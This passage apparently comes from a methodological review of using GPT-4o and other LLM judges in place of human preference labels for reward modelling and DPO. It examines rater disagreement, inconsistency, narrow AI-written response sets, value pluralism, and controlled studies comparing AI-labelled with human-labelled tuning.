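Human labels do not solve the problem if the reward model discards the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on the same two datasets and tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores identified the pairs on which annotators had strong opposing preferences. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, even when the training data included every annotator's vote instead of only the majority's. Models that predicted a range of rewards for each response did better, at 0.58 to 0.65, and the best of them predicted individual votes as accurately as the ordinary models did. A researcher can build such a model from several human votes per pair, but not from one GPT-4o verdict.

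Adding more model judges may not reproduce the variety of opinion found among people. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared disagreement among models with disagreement among people. They had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, with two students per pair. They also derived labels from language models of up to 8 billion parameters, taking the response that was more predictable under each model as its preference. Pairs of models agreed with a weighted kappa above 0.8, except for one pair at 0.75, while the students' kappa was 0.43.

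This comparison exaggerates how alike judges are. Several of the pairs were the same model before and after instruction training, and predictability reflects how ordinary a text is more than how good it is. Still, Mikhailov and colleagues' finding that the best judges agreed with one another more than with people supports the same conclusion, and it came from models that researchers use as judges.

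The pairs that the models disagreed about were also almost entirely different from those that the students disagreed about, perhaps partly because the models disagreed so rarely. In Nakamura and colleagues' political science tasks, however, models tended to disagree on the same texts as experts. Disagreement between models may therefore help to find unclear instructions, but there is little evidence that it can stand in for differences in taste.

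### Asking a judge to play a particular person

Another way to restore variety is to have the judge imitate individual people. *PERSONAJUDGE* tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Nova Premier, and found only small average gains. The judges imitated 32 trained annotators, who chose response A, response B or neutral on pairs from HH-RLHF. A judge received between one and eight of a person's earlier choices, sometimes with that person's spoken explanation of them.

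| Method | Accuracy on harmlessness | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess among three answers | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Judges without examples, average | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judges with the person's examples, average | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without examples | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The examples carried some information about the individual, since replacing them with another person's examples lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. However, the method did not significantly beat a rule that ignores the responses and always guesses the person's most frequent answer. The last row of the table also somewhat overstates the method's performance, because the researchers picked that set-up from 64 after seeing the results.

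Simulating different raters is most useful on pairs where a person disagrees with the majority. On those pairs, about a fifth of the total, the judges predicted the person's answer 36% to 37% of the time, barely better than a random guess. A panel of such simulated raters would mostly reproduce the majority view, with added errors that don't reflect any real person's view. None of the judges was GPT-4o, but the results give no reason to expect that a role-playing prompt would make GPT-4o's labels representative.

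### The doubt that the variety is preference at all

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a human label often doesn't record what somebody prefers, although the argument so far has assumed that it does. The paper cites decades of survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that they form opinions on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. If much of the variation among raters arises this way, a judge that removes it discards nothing of value.

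Ghafouri and colleagues take their most vivid evidence from PRISM, where some participants happened to rate the same response to the same prompt more than once. One participant gave a standard reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues collected 44 cases in which a person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as showing no real attitude and 14 as opinions made up on the spot. Because they selected the cases for inconsistency and did the classification themselves, the 44 cases illustrate the problem but cannot be used to estimate how common it is.

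In the *PluriHarms* dataset (2026), US participants rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the more inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters scored prompts 13 points higher on average. Random errors would not produce this difference, so adding more raters would not remove it.

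The 18.6% is weaker evidence than it appears, because no rater in this analysis answered the same question twice. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm and called a rater inconsistent if their scores varied widely within a theme compared with their scores in general. Someone who distinguishes mild privacy questions from serious ones would count as inconsistent by this measure, while someone who rates the whole theme at 90 would not. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, but using only the less consistent half also changed it on 11. Some of the changes therefore probably come from using a different group of people rather than from removing bad data.

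The participants rated prompts one at a time, so their ratings are not preference labels. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable in many comparisons where one response is clearly better, and they leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

### Why the doubt also affects the judge

If a large share of human labels do not reflect a real preference, they are a poor standard, because a reward model trained on them partly learns chance and wording. Most of the evidence that GPT-4o can predict what people prefer is its agreement with labels like these, so doubts about the labels apply equally to GPT-4o. These doubts also weaken a possible argument for substitution, that a consistent judge gives the answer people would give on reflection.

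Suppose people share a firm preference on 60 of 100 pairs and choose at random on the other 40. Two raters will agree on about 80 pairs. A judge that is right about all 60 and picks the longer answer on the other 40 will also agree with any rater on about 80. But on those 40 pairs, the human labels favor the longer answer half of the time, which gives a reward gap of zero, while the judge's labels favor it every time. A model tuned on the judge's labels would learn to give longer answers from pairs on which people had no preference, even though the judge's agreement rate would match the usual human baseline.

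Human guesses cancel out like this only if they are unbiased. Hurried raters may also favor the longer answer, and a judge that does the same would then agree with them more often by making the same mistake. So a judge's systematic bias can still do harm when raters have no real preference, and it can be harder to detect.

### Asking the same person twice

Researchers can distinguish real differences between people from unsteady answers by asking each person the same question more than once. The 60-to-40 split over prose and bullet points could arise in two kinds of population. In the first, 60% of people always choose prose and 40% always choose bullet points. In the second, each person chooses prose 60% of the time. Two random raters agree on 52% of pairs in both populations, so agreement between raters can't distinguish them. But when the same person is asked again, the two answers match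 100% of the time in the first population and 52% of the time in the second.

A judge that always answers "prose" is wrong for 40% of people if each person has a fixed taste and 40% prefer the alternative. If everyone instead has the same mixed preference and chooses prose more often than not, the judge matches each person's more frequent choice, and its only error is to overstate how strong the preference is.

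Few preference datasets include such repeats. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and their "slightly better" choices were less stable than their "much better" ones. The 68% is close to the 66% rate at which two different people agreed in AlpacaFarm, but the figures come from different tasks, and the 95% interval around the 68% runs from about 57% to 79%. Figures this close from the same task, measured more precisely, would suggest that people disagreed almost entirely because their own choices were inconsistent, rather than because their tastes differed.

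Some differences between people also seem to be stable. In *PluriHarms*, predictions tailored to each participant were more accurate than predictions of the consensus, which would not happen if the variation were pure noise. Part of that gain could reflect how people use the scale, since some may give high scores to everything. *PERSONAJUDGE* found that, among the ten annotators who did both tasks, a person's rate of neutral answers in one task correlated with their rate in the other (0.73). That is a stable habit, but not necessarily a preference for one kind of response. The study did not ask anyone to repeat a judgment, so it is unknown how much of the judges' error was due to people who would have answered differently the second time.

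Repeating items adds little to the cost of a human study. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't answer from memory. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. They also suggest rewording some items without changing the meaning, to catch answers that depend on the phrasing.

Without repeat judgments, researchers can sometimes check existing labels for contradictions. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes testing whether a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This requires one person to have compared at least three responses to the same prompt. The test is lenient, because someone who flips a coin for all three comparisons contradicts themselves only a quarter of the time. Raters can also contradict themselves because they changed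 criteria, for example by judging one pair on grammar and another on fluency.

Raters can each answer consistently and still understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean supportive, and both will reliably repeat their choices. To find out whether they differ in taste or only in how they read the instructions, researchers have to ask them what they thought they were judging.

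## Narrow sets of AI-written responses

The third premise also concerns what raters choose from. A preference dataset can be narrow because its prompts cover few kinds of request, the candidate responses to each prompt resemble one another, or a single labeler chose between them. Replacing GPT-4o with human raters changes the labeler but leaves the prompts and responses the same.

Language models also wrote the candidate responses in well-known human-labeled datasets such as HH-RLHF and PRISM. GPT-4o's labels may therefore cover as wide a range of responses as human labels do, but only because the responses in the human-labeled data are narrow too.

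### What a pair of similar answers cannot show

Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want faith-based comfort, and others would want a secular answer. A group's taste for faith-based answers adds a term to the reward, just as a judge's length bias does. If a pair contains one answer of each kind, enough labels will reveal that taste. If both answers are secular, the term cancels out and the labels look the same whether the group likes or dislikes faith-based answers, so adding more raters wouldn't help.

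The method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten simple features accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six widely used datasets. One such feature was whether the response had several paragraphs with headers.

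Comparisons also have to connect different kinds of response. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) treats comparisons as links in a network of responses. If few links join two groups of responses, the labels contain little information about which group people prefer. In the paper's experiment, the network was poorly connected when nearly all the rejected responses were very bad or nearly all were very good. Poor connection reliably predicted inaccurate learned preferences, though good connection did not guarantee accuracy.

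### The prompts

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five open DPO datasets and used Llama 3.3 70B to sort their prompts by task. In the four general datasets, requests for information made up 37% to 51% of the prompts, while role play, editing, brainstorming and planning made up only 2% to 6% each. HelpSteer, which people rated, had the highest share of information requests at 51%, and UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, had 49%. Both datasets are entirely in English (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025).

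Language models also write many of the prompts. To get variety, the Tülu 3 team and others gave a model short descriptions of invented people and asked it to write what each person might request. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) compared instruction-following prompts made this way with human-written ones and found that the model-written prompts were less diverse on every measure. Conclusions about preference tuning "in general" that are drawn from these datasets are mostly about factual questions, mathematics and code.

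### What people chose and what models wrote

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on candidate responses. It compares the preferences of 15,000 people with the output of 21 language models. The polling firm YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom," and chose among four responses to each.

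One of the four responses was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The same model wrote the other three, with instructions to reflect different perspectives on a value. The researchers selected these three by hand so that one was balanced and the other two leaned in opposite directions.

About 70% of the prompts concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as individual autonomy, diversity and a say in decisions. Choosing a traditional or survival answer counted as 0, a balanced answer as 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression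 answer as 1. A participant's score on each dimension was the average of these choices.

Scores clustered around the middle, but in every country a substantial share of people leaned in each direction on both dimensions. Scores were similar across countries, perhaps because the prompts were not political.

The 21 models then answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaned one way or the other compared with the balanced response. In English, nearly every model leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values. 59% of people scored below every model on at least one of the two dimensions. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some moved toward traditional and survival values.

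The 41% leaves out every choice of the default answer. Participants picked that answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Zhang, Milli and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned toward secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave that side two of the four options. But the exclusion also hides how popular the models' usual kind of answer was, especially in the United States, where participants chose it more often than the other three combined.

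Each participant's score is also based on few choices. A participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or roughly seven on each if evenly divided. An American who chose the default at the average rate would have about three choices left per dimension. Someone who made those three choices at random among the remaining responses would score away from the exact middle about three times in four. Some of the variety in participants' scores is therefore probably due to chance, while the models' scores average over many more answers. The survey is good evidence that people often want answers that models rarely give by default, but 41% is a rough estimate of how many people the models suit.

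### Asking for four answers at once

The candidate responses in a preference dataset usually come from sampling one or more models a few times independently on the same prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that 60% to 80% of sets of four sampled answers contained no traditional answer or no survival-oriented one. On average across the models, 15% of sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because answers can vary more in wording without varying more in the values they express.

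Sampling more answers is an inefficient way to fix this. If each answer independently has a 4% chance of being traditional, a set of four will include at least one 15% of the time, since 1 − 0.96⁴ = 0.15. Reaching 60% would take 23 answers per prompt, far more than a rater can compare.

To get more varied answers, Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked one model for all four in a single request, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The model writes the answers in sequence, so each can depend on the ones before it. A secular first answer then makes another secular answer less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling. Average coverage rose from 15% to 60% for traditional values and from 30% to 53% for survival values, although the instruction mentioned neither.

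They then tested whether the wider sets let a model learn a value that it doesn't express by default. They took opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidates: repeated samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and four diverse answers from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o labeled the response that best expressed a given value as the preferred one, and the researchers used these labels in four ways:

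- Prompting put ten prompts with their preferred responses into the model's instructions, with no training.
- Supervised tuning trained the model to imitate the preferred responses.
- DPO followed a round of supervised tuning.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also applied after supervised tuning, is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

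GPT-4o also scored the results, which are reported as win rates against the original model. The table shows the average win rates across two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Target value and method | Repeated samples, one model | PRISM's original responses, 21 models | Four diverse answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional: prompting | 50% | 51% | 56% |
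| Traditional: supervised tuning | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| Traditional: DPO | 49% | 55% | 81% |
| Traditional: GRPO | 56% | 59% | 81% |
| Survival: prompting | 42% | 51% | 48% |
| Survival: supervised tuning | 50% | 61% | 76% |
| Survival: DPO | 55% | 61% | 83% |
| Survival: GRPO | 53% | 64% | 84% |

The diverse answers also helped with the values the models already favored. With DPO, the win rate for self-expression rose from 63% with repeated samples to 91% with diverse answers, and the rate for secular-rational values rose from 52% to 67%. With PRISM's original responses, the rates were 62% and 52%. Secular-rational values gained the least, with win rates of 55% to 60% under the other three methods. Prompting toward survival values did not work with any of the data.

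Zhang, Milli and colleagues conclude that existing data fail to teach these values. That conclusion is somewhat too strong for PRISM's original responses, which moved the tuned models toward survival values by 11 to 14 points. The GRPO comparison is also somewhat uneven, because models trained on the sampled answers tended to collapse into refusals or into answering "no" to almost everything, so the researchers often had to keep them closer to the starting model. The DPO runs used the same setting for all three kinds of data in nearly every case, and the diverse answers had just as clear an advantage there.

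For existing pipelines, the most useful comparison is between the table's last two columns. One model asked for variety did better than 21 models sampled independently in every row except the one for prompting toward survival values. Tülu 3's pool of 22 models therefore doesn't guarantee that the answers differ in ways people care about.

### The dataset that followed

The same team used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people labeled each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt. PRISM's raters came from many more countries, but almost all of its comparisons are in English.

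Community Alignment offers a wider set of answers, but limits remain. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses, so their variety is limited to how one model represents diverse values. It also wrote the ready-made prompts and was instructed to avoid politics, physical and mental health, and several other subjects, although annotators then added their own prompts. The annotators needed some English even to work in Hindi or Portuguese, and many of those over 55 needed help with the software by video call. The researchers managed to balance subsets of the annotators by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

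### Classifying an answer and choosing for a person

Unlike in most preference experiments, GPT-4o in this study judged which of two responses was closer to one end of a value dimension, using instructions that defined both ends. People can check such a judgment against the definition. On the hand-labeled survey responses, GPT-4o was right 80% to 84% of the time for traditional and secular-rational values and 88% to 91% for survival and self-expression values, depending on the language. On 120 pairs of answers to PRISM prompts, with instructions that allowed ties, it was right 86% and 78% of the time, respectively.

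An accuracy rate makes sense when GPT-4o classifies values because the correct answer doesn't depend on who is asking. "Which response is better?" has no such answer when people want different things, so GPT-4o can match only some of them. A researcher can therefore use GPT-4o to classify values without accepting it as a substitute for the people who hold them.

The difference also explains why using the same judge for labeling and scoring was reasonable here. Zhang, Milli and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could learn GPT-4o's criterion from each kind of data, so GPT-4o's verdict was the right measure of success even where it misapplied the definition. The result does not show that religious users would like the model tuned toward traditional values, which researchers could learn only by asking them.

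Errors of 10% to 20% could still shift the coverage figures by several points, especially for rare kinds of answer, but they are unlikely to account for a rise from 15% to 60%.

### How alike AI-written text is

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured the sameness of AI-written text without reference to values. In *Artificial Hivemind*, they argue that models repeat themselves and one another on open-ended requests. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. They described the responses as forming two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

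*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found one dominant idea and many rare ones. Time was compared to a river in 80.5% of responses, a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, with some responses using several metaphors. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

Their main objection is to how similarity was measured. *Artificial Hivemind* counted two responses as alike if their similarity score exceeded 0.8, but 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also exceeded 0.8, simply because both responses answered the same prompt. Pairs in the original study exceeded this threshold two to three times as often, so some sameness remained after accounting for the shared prompt. Without human answers to the same prompts, nobody can say whether people would have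 been more original.

The critique strengthens the case for asking a model for variety. If the rare ideas already appear by default, better instructions can elicit them more often without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised measured diversity.

Where a human baseline exists, people's text is usually more varied, but the gap depends on the measure. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), human-written training text scored 89 for variety of wording and AI-written text scored 80. The two were nearly level on variety of meaning, at 0.97 and 0.95. These texts were for supervised training, not preference pairs. AI-generated preference data can also be fairly varied in wording. *BridgeAlign* (2026), which covers the humanities and social sciences, reports 1.3 to 1.9 times the lexical diversity of the other preference datasets it examined. However, the faith-based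 answer could still be missing, because varied wording does not guarantee varied opinions.

Datasets with human labels differ as well. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) estimated how strongly the labels in three of them favor various traits. Annotators for MultiPref and PRISM favored polite responses (0.14 and 0.15), while votes from a public chatbot arena showed almost no such preference (0.01). MultiPref annotators also clearly favored bold and italic text (0.17), but PRISM annotators barely did (0.01). The raters may have had different tastes, but the responses they compared also differed. PRISM limited responses to 256 tokens (roughly 200 words), which left little room for elaborate formatting.

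Using a single labeler also makes the ratings more uniform. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports that the average score from a panel of judges had a correlation of 0.89 with UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings and 0.62 with ratings by a mixture of simulated personas. One model's ratings were therefore easier to predict than a mixture's, but no people took part, so the comparison doesn't show how either set compares with human ratings.

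Adding human-written answers would widen the range, but raters might not choose them. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with human-written ones from an online platform. They judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but still preferred it in 60.4%. The researchers asked both questions on the same screen, so one judgment may have influenced the other.

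### When more sources made models less safe

A wider mix of sources can also do harm. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to tune six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs built from the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. The training sets differed only in where the responses came from and how the winner was chosen. They sent each tuned model 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated the responses for harm from 1 to 5, with a 5 counting as a successful attack. A second, cruder measure counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusals.

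| Source of the preference pairs | Successful attacks, GPT-4o's ratings | Successful attacks, refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own responses, best and worst chosen by a reward model | 14% | 54% |
| Responses from 11 models, chosen by a reward model | 22% | 36% |
| The original human-labeled pairs | 26% | 74% |
| Responses from six small models, chosen by a reward model | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o's response preferred to the model's own | 54% | 77% |
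| A larger model's response preferred to the model's own | 55% | 85% |
| A response that people had chosen in the original data, preferred to the model's own | 57% | 86% |

These are averages over the six models. On five general benchmarks, by contrast, the choice of source changed each model's average by at most about two points.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the model learning GPT-4o's style instead of which requests to refuse. When GPT-4o wrote every preferred response and the model in training wrote every rejected one, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. A simple classifier could also tell the two groups of responses apart with almost no errors. DPO only requires the model to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, so the model could fit the labels by learning style alone. When the same model writes both responses, style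 doesn't reveal which one is preferred. The safest models came from data in which the preferred and rejected responses were moderately easy to tell apart. If the responses were too similar, the labels may have contained too little information about safety.

The shortcut remains a hypothesis because the researchers couldn't identify the feature behind it. They separately tested three changes to the pairs that compared human-chosen responses with the model's own. The attack rate was 51% before any change, 49% after evening out length, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after matching relevance to the prompt.

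A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the three worst designs changed how responses were labeled as well as where they came from. In those designs, the outside response won automatically, and nobody checked whether it was safer than the one it beat. The fairer comparison is between the model's own responses and the 11-model pool, since a reward model picked the winners in both. By GPT-4o's ratings, the model's own responses led to fewer successful attacks in all six cases, sometimes by only two or three points. When attacks were scored by refusal phrases instead, the pool did better in five cases and tied in the sixth. GPT-4o's ratings may be the better measure, because a response can be harmless without using a stock refusal, but the claim that self-generated data beat the widest pool depends on those ratings.

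### Narrow data by design

Narrow data suit an experiment about a single trait. In a varied pool, longer answers may also have more headings, more caveats and a particular author, and the researcher can't tell from a label which of these led to the preference. If the two responses differ only in, say, formality, the researcher can attribute a change in the tuned model to formality. Generating both responses with the same model removes differences between authors. Geng and colleagues also deliberately limited the contrast, by pairing responses from a larger and a smaller model.

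GPT-4o is also easier to defend as the labeler in such a design, because the researcher can define the trait and check a sample of labels by hand. Such an experiment can show that DPO makes a model more formal and how quickly, but not how much formality people would give up for a clearer or more accurate answer, because no pair in the data involves that tradeoff.

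## Experiments that change only who labels the data

The fourth premise is that a finding made with a judge's labels would also appear with human labels. Agreement rates and bias measurements provide only indirect evidence about this. To test it directly, researchers tune two models that differ only in who labeled the data. Both runs use the same prompts, response pairs and starting model, and the researchers put equal effort into choosing the settings for each. People then compare the results without knowing which model is which, since a judge might favor the model tuned on its own labels.

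Changing who labels the data for a single training method shows only whether the two kinds of labels produce equally good models. Many papers claim that one method beats another, and testing whether that result depends on the labeler takes four runs, with each method trained on both kinds of labels. Suppose people score method A at 60 and method B at 55 when both learn from human labels, and at 58 and 59 when both learn from a judge's labels. Neither score changes by more than four points, but that is enough to put B ahead of A.

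The test also needs a control model tuned on random labels. If it does as well as the models tuned on human and AI labels, equal results for those two show only that the labels didn't matter.

Four studies come fairly close to this design. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared human labels with those of Google's PaLM 2 Large. *The Paradox of Preference* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with the rule of always choosing the larger model's response.

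| Study | Labels compared | Who scored the tuned models | Main departure from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 Large, human | Human raters | AI labels recorded degrees of preference, human labels only a winner |
| Devanathan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, human | GPT-4, plus three people for one pair of models | Extra tuning for the human-label models only |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o, human, mixtures | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A reward model had reversed 20% to 25% of the human labels |
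| Geng and colleagues | GPT-4o, model size | Answer keys and automatic checks, plus one LLM judge | No human labels or human scoring |

AlpacaFarm is another of these studies. Its crowdworkers preferred the model tuned on human labels to the one tuned on GPT-4's labels. None of the five studies combines GPT-4o's labels, unedited human labels and human scoring.

### Equal win rates with PaLM 2

Lee and colleagues made the best early case for substitution. They took about 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries and more than 40,000 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness from HH-RLHF. PaLM 2 Large labeled the same pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and one on the AI labels, then used reinforcement learning to tune PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model.

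For summaries and helpfulness, three human raters per item ranked the models' outputs without ties. The tuned models' summaries were about a quarter longer than the starting model's, so the researchers also estimated win rates at equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpfulness | Helpfulness, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
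| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

For harmlessness, raters judged each response separately. They rated 64% of the starting model's responses harmless, compared with 76% after tuning on human labels and 88% after tuning on AI labels. The human labels for this task may have been unusually noisy, since a reward model trained on them predicted new human labels correctly 72% of the time, compared with 79% for summaries.

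This is good evidence because the scorers were human and, unlike those in AlpacaFarm, had not labeled the training data. But finding no significant difference doesn't rule out a modest one. The study spread about 2,000 evaluation items over several comparisons. If one head-to-head comparison used 400 of them, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about five points either way.

The comparison also did not fully isolate the effect of the labeler. PaLM 2's labels were probabilities, such as 60% for one summary and 40% for the other, so they showed how close each pair was. For summaries, the two reward models started from different versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, because each version worked better with one kind of label. The researchers chose the final version of every tuned model, including those tuned on human labels, from four candidates, using an LLM judge's win rates and their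 own reading of about a dozen examples. Using the LLM judge for both kinds of model could have made them more alike than their labels alone would have.

Models with equal win rates can still behave differently. When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they noticed that the model tuned on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, when the model tuned on AI labels did not. The latter sometimes wrote less fluently, with run-on sentences. These patterns are unconfirmed, since a blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

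### How much the labels mattered

Lee and colleagues also varied the judge and found that its agreement with human raters poorly predicted how well the tuned model performed. On summaries that human raters had compared with high confidence, PaLM 2 Large agreed with them 78% of the time and PaLM 2 Extra-Small only 63%. Yet human raters preferred the model tuned on the small judge's labels to the starting model in 68% of comparisons, not significantly less often than the 71% for the model tuned on the large judge's labels. After adjusting for summary length, both win rates were 59%.

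Changing the labeling prompt had a clearer effect. Giving PaLM 2 Large more detailed instructions and asking it to reason first raised its agreement with people only from 76% to 78%. But human raters preferred the model tuned on the resulting labels to the one tuned on the simpler prompt's labels in 59% of comparisons (55% at equal length). The reward model trained on the simpler prompt's labels predicted human choices more accurately (77.9% against 74.2%), even though it led to worse summaries. Human raters could therefore detect the effects of a change in labels, but neither PaLM 2 Large's agreement with people nor the reward model's accuracy predicted those effects well.

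Devanathan and colleagues used 5,240 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. The dataset had both the users' votes and GPT-4 Turbo's choices for the same pairs. They tuned Zephyr-7B, an open model, on each set of labels with DPO. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave 6.99 out of 10 to the model tuned on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, 6.72 to the one tuned on human labels and 6.75 to the starting model.

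GPT-4, the MT-Bench judge, might have favored the model tuned on labels from the closely related GPT-4 Turbo, so three in-house annotators compared the two tuned models' answers without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they preferred the model tuned on GPT-4 Turbo's labels in 63 cases and the one tuned on human labels in 46, with 51 ties. Devanathan and colleagues take this as support for the MT-Bench result, but if the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight.

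The study happens to include the control that the others lack. To test the effect of noise, the researchers reversed a growing share of the labels and tuned the model again:

| Share of labels reversed | MT-Bench score, GPT-4 Turbo's labels | MT-Bench score, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.99 | 6.72 |
| 25% | 7.01 | 6.73 |
| 50% | 7.08 | 6.70 |
| 75% | 6.98 | 6.58 |

If the researchers chose at random which half of the pairs to reverse, both datasets end up with random labels on the same pairs and no information about the labelers' preferences. The two models still scored 7.08 and 6.70, a wider gap than with the original labels, so those preferences can't explain it. The cause could be an unreported difference between the two set-ups or luck in training, though luck is less likely because the paper reports averages of four runs. Either way, the original gap of 0.27 is not evidence that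 GPT-4 Turbo's labels were better.

Changing the labels did affect the score when the same procedure was used on a larger dataset. With about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, reversing half of GPT-4's labels lowered the score from 7.23 to 6.40, and reversing three quarters lowered it to 5.93. The Chatbot Arena set may have been too small to show an effect.

Uneven tuning can also change which labels appear better. Devanathan and colleagues tried eleven values of β, the setting that limits how far DPO moves a model, but only for models trained on human labels. The best value raised the human-label model's score from 6.72 to 7.18, above that of the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo labels, for which they had not tuned β.

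This study is also the only one of the four that ran several training methods on both kinds of labels. DPO beat IPO, a variant meant to reduce overfitting, on all but the smallest of four amounts of data. It also beat conservative DPO, a variant meant to tolerate wrong labels, at all four noise levels. The order was the same for human and GPT-4 Turbo labels in all eight comparisons.

This result is weaker support for the fourth premise than it first appears, because even random labels gave nearly the same DPO scores as real ones in this experiment. The ranking of the methods probably reflects the algorithms and the pairs, and might have been the same with any labeler. GPT-4 also did all of the scoring, so the result doesn't show that people would rank the methods in the same order.

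### A rule that never reads the answers

Geng and colleagues used a rule that always picked the response from the larger of two small Qwen 2.5 models (3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters). GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5% of the 264,806 pairs and disagreed on the other roughly 52,000.

The similar benchmark averages after tuning, 63.4 with the rule's labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's, hide some larger differences:

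| Benchmark | Starting model | Larger model always wins | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 46.8 | 57.7 | 62.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.2 | 42.6 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 71.3 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 66.1 | 69.4 | 69.9 |

The model tuned on GPT-4o's labels scored clearly higher on TruthfulQA than the model tuned with the rule, but slightly lower in mathematics. It also scored lower on AlpacaEval 2, where its answers were about 200 characters longer. Geng and colleagues suggest that the model learned to write longer responses because GPT-4o preferred them when labeling the pairs, and that AlpacaEval 2's length correction then lowered its score.

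Another of their experiments helps explain the similar averages. The researchers built 21 datasets by pairing seven Qwen models of different sizes, and used GPT-4o to measure the average gap in quality between the winning and losing responses. The benchmark average after tuning rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Both Tülu 3's data and the pairs from the 3-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter models have larger gaps than that, so any labeler that usually picks the better response can be expected to produce about the same average on them.

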